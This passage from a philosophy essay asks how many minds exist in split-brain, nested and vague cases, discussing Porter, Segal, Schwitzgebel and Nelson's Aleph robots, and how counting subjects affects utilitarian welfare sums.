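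The table gives the number of minds that each position most naturally predicts. "Organised interaction" means functionalism without an anti-nesting principle, and "living organism" means the simple view that each organism is one subject. The table leaves out illusionists, who may deny that there is anything further to predict. The last column shows where the positions differ.

| Case | Organised interaction | IIT | Ontological unity | Living organism | Do they differ? |
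|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete split | Two, unless the remaining links do enough | Two | One or two, depending on whether the cut divides the physical whole | One | **Yes** |
| BT's partial split | One | One | One or two, for the same reason | One | Only if the cut divided a physical whole |
| Isolated cortex | None in the tissue, if slow waves stop it working properly | A separate mind in the tissue, perhaps a very faint one | None in the tissue, unless it forms a suitable whole | None in the tissue | **Yes**, on whether any faint experience remains |
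| Hogan twins | Two, possibly with shared experiences | Two with nothing shared, or one if the pair has the higher Φ | Two with nothing shared, or one | Two, if they are two organisms | **Yes**, on sharing |
| Octopus | One, plus one for each arm that has the right organisation | One or several, none inside another | One or several, none inside another | One | **Yes** |
| Human group | The members, and possibly the group as well | Only the members, unless the group has a higher Φ | Only the members | Only the members | **Yes** |

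## Whether the number of minds must be a definite fact

People who disagree about how many minds a split-brain patient has usually agree that there is a right answer and that it is a whole number. Porter thinks there must be an exact fact about conscious experience for every possible physical state. His main argument against computational theories of mind now starts from this belief, not from quantum physics.

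### Porter's argument from vagueness

Porter accepts that no exact number of hairs makes the difference between being bald and not being bald. He thinks this is harmless because "bald" is only a rough description. A person is different, he argues, because she exists and has her experiences whether or not anyone describes her. His reasoning is roughly this:

1. Whether a self exists, and what it is experiencing, is always an exact matter.
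2. Physical aggregates and computational states have inexact edges, unless somebody chooses where to draw the line.
3. So a self is neither a physical aggregate nor a computational state.

In *qualia ... are non-binary*, Porter thinks that an experience is always one particular experience, even if the person who has it can't fully describe it. He compares a conscious state to the position of an unmeasured electron. One can coherently say that the electron is in one place, that it is in many places in different worlds, or that it has no position at all. But it makes no sense to say that it has a position that is nowhere in particular.

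This comparison is more convincing about what an experience is like than about how many subjects there are. Every droplet in the sky may have an exact position even though there is no exact number of clouds. Porter would answer that clouds, like baldness, depend on how we describe things, but selves do not. His opponents deny that selves differ in this way.

The claim about inexact edges applies to both a brain's matter and its state. Brains constantly gain and lose atoms, and nothing marks the exact moment when an atom stops being part of one. Similarly, a transistor might work reliably as a 0 with no electrons and as a 1 with 1,000, but with 569 it might not clearly be either. Engineers only have to keep the device out of such states, but Porter thinks a theory of consciousness has to cover every physically possible state.

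A functionalist could still draw an exact line. She might propose that a person sees one shade of red when 4,000 colour neurons are firing and another when 4,001 are. But she would also have to specify what makes a cell a colour neuron (perhaps having at least ten receptors of the right kind) and how far along the cell a signal must travel to count as firing. Porter takes the arbitrariness of these choices as evidence that the theory is of the wrong kind. This evidence isn't conclusive, because physics also contains numbers that nobody can explain, such as the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's. But that ratio relates two simple things with exact properties, while "receptor" and "firing" are themselves inexact terms.

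Antony (2006), in *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness*, argues more cautiously that if our concept of a conscious state is sharp, and rightly so, then common versions of several familiar theories of consciousness are false. A functionalist could accept this conditional and conclude that consciousness is less sharp than we think.

### Could experience be vague too?

Porter mentions the objection that states of mind may be as vague as states of the brain. He usually answers that the vagueness is in our words rather than our experiences. A woman may be unsure whether to call a cushion red or orange, but she still sees it as some particular shade.

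That doesn't show that there is always an exact fact about whether someone is having any experience, for example as she falls asleep. A LessWrong commenter suggested that having experiences might be like connectedness in a network of points and lines. A network is either connected or not, but a connected one can be barely or very well connected. Porter asked whether a barely present experience would be halfway between something and nothing, or just a faint experience that was fully present. He added that some differences have no middle. For example, a loop is either closed or not, and nothing is topologically "almost closed". This shows only that consciousness could have a sharp boundary.

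Schwitzgebel argues that our inability to imagine being only borderline conscious doesn't show that consciousness has a sharp edge. Imagining what a state is like means imagining a definite experience, he points out, so no borderline case could pass the test of being imagined. He compares requiring this test to refusing to accept that a shade is only borderline green until someone matches it to a sample that is definitely green.

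Porter also considers the objection that we might be able to classify a system's states exactly by what the system does. The same commenter argued that a working computer's physical states fall into separate "islands". Each island corresponds to one computational state, and the machine never enters the states between islands while working normally. If brains are similar, a healthy brain is always in a definite computational state.

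Porter's reply uses an imaginary computer made of orbiting bodies. A large body in a certain orbit stands for 1, and an empty orbit stands for 0. To read the bit, the computer sends in a lightweight probe, which swings round and comes back if the orbit is occupied. A probe that turns through 180 degrees has clearly come back, and one that turns through 90 degrees has not. Somewhere in between, the next part of the computer stops registering the probe. But where this happens depends on how that part is arranged, and its own response can be borderline too, so the output doesn't provide an exact line.

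The orbiting computer shows that some possible states have no definite classification. A functionalist can still hold that ordinary people always have definite experiences, because the example doesn't show that any person has ever been in such a state. Porter's own theory doesn't automatically do better. He admits that even if entanglement mattered for thought, this alone would not solve his problem about vagueness.

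The commenter also questioned why a definite experience needs a definite set of particles. Perhaps many boundaries around a brain are equally good, and whatever lies inside each has the same experience. He said that extending the boundary to include the table in front of him would not change what he was experiencing. But if what lies inside each boundary has the experience, it is hard to see why there is only one subject.

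### The brain with one atom fewer

Peter Unger raised a similar problem about clouds in 1980. Because a cloud's edge is fuzzy, millions of slightly different collections of droplets are equally good candidates for being the cloud, so it seems that either all of them are clouds or none are. Most people can accept this, because little depends on exactly how many clouds there are. In 2004, Unger applied the same reasoning to people.

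Segal (2025), in *Materialism and Mental Manyism*, turns this into an argument against materialism about human beings. Slightly simplified, and applied to a woman called Ann, it goes:

1. If Ann is a material thing, some collection of particles makes her up.
2. Many other collections, each differing from hers by at most a few particles, also make something up.
3. Ann is conscious, so each of these other things is conscious too.
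4. So there are very many conscious beings where Ann is.
5. But there are not very many conscious beings where Ann is.
6. So Ann is not a material thing.

If 20 atoms are borderline parts of Ann and any combination of them can be counted as part of her, there are $2^{20}$ candidates for being Ann, or just over a million. This is the system/subsystem problem again, but it applies to any view on which a person is an ordinary material object, computational or not.

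Segal rejects the extra subjects mainly because of what they would imply for ethics. If they existed and two patients needed the same kidney, we ought to give it to the one with the larger surface area, all else being equal, because more conscious beings would survive. Ann would risk millions of lives by going bungee jumping. Strict counting has even stranger results if every selection of borderline atoms makes a subject. Each additional borderline atom would then double the number of subjects, so a patient with 30 more borderline atoms than another would contain about a billion times as many subjects.

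Materialists have several ways to resist. One is to say that only the word is vague. We can make "cloud" precise in many ways, and each picks out exactly one candidate. So it is true that there is exactly one cloud, although no particular collection is definitely the cloud. Segal doubts this works for "conscious". He thinks nothing is borderline conscious, and that nothing in the word's meaning prevents two overlapping things from both being conscious, just as two overlapping things can both be blue. Also, when Ann thinks "I am conscious", she seems to be thinking about one definite thing, herself.

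Another way out is to say that Ann is a single object with inexact edges, so that some atoms are neither definitely parts of her nor definitely not. Segal argues that if the precise collections of atoms also make up objects, each of these objects is neither definitely Ann nor definitely distinct from her. Then it can't definitely lack consciousness, which Ann definitely has, because that would make the two definitely distinct. So if nothing is borderline conscious, it must be conscious. A materialist could deny that these precise objects exist, but Segal argues that she can't make this denial definitely true. It then wouldn't be definitely false that there are millions of subjects where Ann is, which he finds nearly as bad.

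Ted Sider proposed that whether something is conscious depends partly on its surroundings. Ann's brain minus one atom might then fail to be conscious simply because it is part of a larger conscious brain. The exclusion postulate has a similar effect. Segal thinks that if any feature of a thing depends only on the thing itself, consciousness does. But this is an intuition, and a materialist might reasonably give it up to avoid the conclusion that Ann's head contains a million subjects.

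The philosopher David Lewis suggested that we normally count by "almost identity", treating things as one if they overlap almost completely. Luke Roelofs applies this to ethics, arguing that relieving the pain of more beings is better only if we count the beings in this way. Segal thinks it is overwhelmingly plausible that ethics requires strict counting. Strict counting seems wrong in this case, because the million candidates share nearly every neuron and a single painkiller works on all of them. If what matters is how much pain there is, and the candidates share one pain, it may not matter how many of them have it.

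Porter could accept much of Segal's argument and still believe in a physical self. Segal assumes that the only good material candidates for being a person are ordinary objects, such as brains and bodies, which have fuzzy edges. Porter's entangled wholes, if they existed, would have exact edges, so Segal's objection wouldn't apply to them. Segal's argument therefore gives people a reason to want something like these wholes to exist, but no evidence that they do.

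### Aleph and its robots

Schwitzgebel draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same kind of difficulty. In *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons*, Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2023) describe a computer called Aleph that orbits a planet and communicates constantly with 200 humanoid robots on the surface. The idea comes from Ann Leckie's novel *Ancillary Justice*. They assume that computers can be conscious and that consciousness depends on how a system processes information.

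If Aleph does all the thinking and the robots only supply pictures and sound, there is one mind. If the robots do all the thinking and Aleph only relays messages, there are 200. If Aleph and the robots all think for themselves and exchange messages that each has to interpret, there are 201. If the connections are so fast and direct that it hardly matters where processing happens, there is again one mind, spread over 201 places.

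The interesting cases lie between the last two. Suppose 20 robots look at a field of flowers. Sixteen judge that half the flowers are blue, and four judge that 70% are. Aleph might combine their judgements into a weighted average of 54% and send this back to the robots, and each might partly revise its judgement. Plans could compete similarly. One robot's plan to pick the nearest flower might have a strength of 3.4, and Aleph's plan to pick a different one a strength of 2.6. The stronger plan wins, whether it came from the robot or from Aleph. This looks partly like a group of people talking and partly like one person making up her mind.

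We can imagine a long series of such systems, each with slightly more connection between its parts than the one before. The first clearly has 201 minds and the last clearly has one. It would be surprising if one slight increase in connection turned 201 minds into one, so Schwitzgebel and Nelson conclude that some systems in the middle have no definite number of minds. They add that other numbers are possible, such as ten, with one mind for each platoon of 20 robots, or 202, if the whole system has a mind in addition to Aleph's and the robots'.

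Someone could reply that gradual changes sometimes have sudden effects, as when cooling water freezes. Schwitzgebel and Nelson accept that this could happen in some systems, but see no reason why it should happen in all of them, and always at the point where the number of minds changes. Someone could also reply that the number might change sharply without any noticeable change in how the system works. No robot would then report that it had just become a separate person, and Schwitzgebel and Nelson think this would separate consciousness too far from psychology.

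Schwitzgebel and Nelson also describe two robots that share most of their circuitry. One robot has experiences α, β, γ and δ, and the other has β, γ, δ and ε. Shared circuits produce β, γ and δ. If someone switches off α and ε, are there still two minds? They make the case more striking by imagining 200 robots that share 999,999 experiences, each with one minor experience of its own, such as a faint shape at the edge of its vision. If one mind remains after the faint shapes are switched off, a tiny change has removed 199 minds, but if 200 remain, they all have exactly the same experiences from the same circuits.

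This example is more troubling for people who think the number of minds matters than for people who think it is definite. If we count bundles of experiences that are all unified with one another, there are exactly 200 bundles before the switch and exactly one after it. It seems absurd that so much should depend on a faint shape, and someone who thinks so could conclude that the number of subjects matters less than we usually suppose.

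Porter agrees with Schwitzgebel and Nelson that if minds depend on degrees of functional connection, the number of minds won't always be definite. Schwitzgebel and Nelson think minds do depend on such connection, and they accept that the number is sometimes indefinite. Porter thinks an indefinite number is impossible and therefore denies that minds depend on connection in this way. The robot example can't show which view is right, because functionalism is one of its starting assumptions.

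Accepting vagueness doesn't always help functionalists either. In the "fading qualia" argument, one of their best, someone's neurons are replaced one at a time with chips that do the same job. If her experiences faded while she kept insisting that nothing had changed, she would be badly wrong about her own mind, so functionalists conclude that her experiences would not fade. Mogensen argues in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that one can resist this conclusion by assuming that consciousness has vague boundaries and that conscious brain activity has a certain holistic structure. So one can believe that wholes matter to consciousness without sharing Porter's view that everything about them is exact.

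### Cutting one fibre at a time

The Effective Altruism Forum post *Mind is uncountable* argues for a conclusion like Schwitzgebel and Nelson's using the example of a human brain. It assumes that a tiny physical change can make only a tiny mental change, and that completely dividing a brain produces two separate experiences. The post describes surgeons dividing an awake patient's brain one nerve fibre at a time. She begins with one experience and ends with two. If cutting a single fibre turned one experience into two, a tiny physical change would have had a large mental effect, which the first assumption rules out. So there must be states between having one experience and having two.

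The evidence from split-brain patients leaves the assumption about dividing a brain in doubt, though the post requires only that a complete division is possible in principle. The step to in-between states is also open to question, because a number can jump even when everything else changes smoothly. The equation $x^2 = c$ has one solution when $c$ is 0 and two when $c$ is slightly larger, $\sqrt{c}$ and $-\sqrt{c}$, but at first the two are almost the same. Similarly, the patient's experience might suddenly split at one particular fibre into two experiences that were nearly identical to each other and to the original.

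The post suggests, more interestingly, that unity itself has degrees. When someone looks at a tree, the green of a leaf seems closely joined to the leaf's shape, less closely to the sky, and even less to the sound of traffic. If so, cutting fibres might gradually loosen the links between two groups of experiences. The post proposes dropping the exclusion postulate and describing experience as a network of stronger and weaker links, which we could still divide into separate minds when convenient.

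The post concludes that the number of minds need not be an integer. But a fraction can be exact too. One and a half minds would be an odd result, but very different from there being no fact about whether there were one or two. Porter allows that conscious states might form a continuum, as long as each physical state corresponds exactly to a point on it. So if the links had exact strengths, the view in *Mind is uncountable* could meet his demand for exactness without giving a whole number of minds.

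### Adding up welfare

Utilitarians want to add up how well things go for every subject, so they need to know what to count. Suppose three conscious units, A, B and C, together form a conscious whole. There are at least four ways to count them:

| Rule | Subjects counted | Total | Total with $n$ units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the smallest | A, B, C | 3 | $n$ |
| Only the largest | ABC | 1 | 1 |
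| Both layers | A, B, C, ABC | 4 | $n + 1$ |
| Every non-empty combination | A, B, C, AB, AC, BC, ABC | 7 | $2^n - 1$ |

With ten units, the totals would be 10, 1, 11 and 1,023. If every subject we count is in equal pain, which counting rule we use can change what we ought to do. If we can help either the three-unit system or five separate people, we should help the system only if every combination of units counts as a subject.

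Tomasik, who thinks that minds nest, considers each of these rules. In the nation of China example, counting only the smallest minds would leave out the collective one, and counting only the largest would leave out the citizens. The smallest minds might also be neurons or atoms, and the largest mind might be the whole multiverse.

Counting both layers leaves no one out in a simple case like A, B and C. In a real body, though, one has to decide which layers there are. Tomasik asks whether pairs of cells count as well as single cells, and whether each lung counts or only the pair. He uses this method in practice but doesn't think it is principled.

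Counting every combination requires no such choices, but it includes scattered systems that nobody would regard as a subject. One could count only combinations whose parts are connected. If A touches B and B touches C, but A doesn't touch C, this rule removes AC and leaves six of the seven combinations. The rule helps little in real cases, because a person's body together with a cubic centimetre of the air in front of her forehead is also connected. Tomasik thinks such a system should count for almost nothing beyond what the body already counts for.

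His most promising idea is to describe the pattern of processing involved in each kind of experience, such as a certain type of fear, and count only the smallest systems that have the pattern. This leaves out the air, since the body has the pattern without it. Tomasik worries that there may be an astronomical number of patterns, and that a shorter list might leave out experiences that matter. The idea also seems to have the same fault as counting only the smallest minds. If A and ABC both have the pattern for fear, ABC is not the smallest system that has it, so ABC's fear would not count.

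Tomasik says he doesn't know the right answer and hopes that later generations will do better. He points out that the same problem arises for things other than minds. Someone who wanted to make as many paperclips as possible would have to decide whether a paperclip minus its ends counts as another paperclip.

Similar questions arise about ordinary animals. Researchers at Rethink Priorities have considered whether brains contain conscious subsystems whose experiences the person or animal can't report. If they do, and larger brains contain more of them, an elephant's welfare might count for more than a human's, and a human's for more than a hen's. The researchers thought such subsystems unlikely, and denied that the possibility was a good reason to favour humans over other animals.

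A reader of their work raised the system/subsystem problem by asking why his brain minus one neuron isn't also conscious. One of the researchers, speaking only for himself, replied that it probably is, but that it overlaps so much with the whole brain that counting both would be double counting.

Treating two systems that overlap heavily as one mind is sensible, but it leaves open how much overlap is enough. Suppose we removed neurons one at a time until only half the brain was left. Each stage would overlap almost completely with the one before, yet the last would be very different from the first. Any cut-off would be as arbitrary as an exact number of hairs below which someone counts as bald.

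Roelofs and Sebo consider a related case, in which two subjects share a single pain. If the subjects have little else in common, it seems right to count the pain twice, but if they share nearly all their experiences, it seems right to count it once. Roelofs and Sebo suggest that both judgements could be correct if the importance of a feeling depends on the rest of the mind it belongs to. The value of a shared pain could then change gradually with how much the subjects' experiences overlap, and we would not always need to know how many subjects there were.

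Even if there is no fact about which of the four rules is correct, some choices are clear. If every subject suffers equally, helping eight separate people is better than helping A, B and C's system under all four rules, since the system contains at most seven subjects under any of them. Helping only two separate people would be better than helping the system if we counted only the largest mind, but worse under the other three rules. Someone who thinks none of the rules is definitely correct would have to accept that neither choice is definitely better in this second case.
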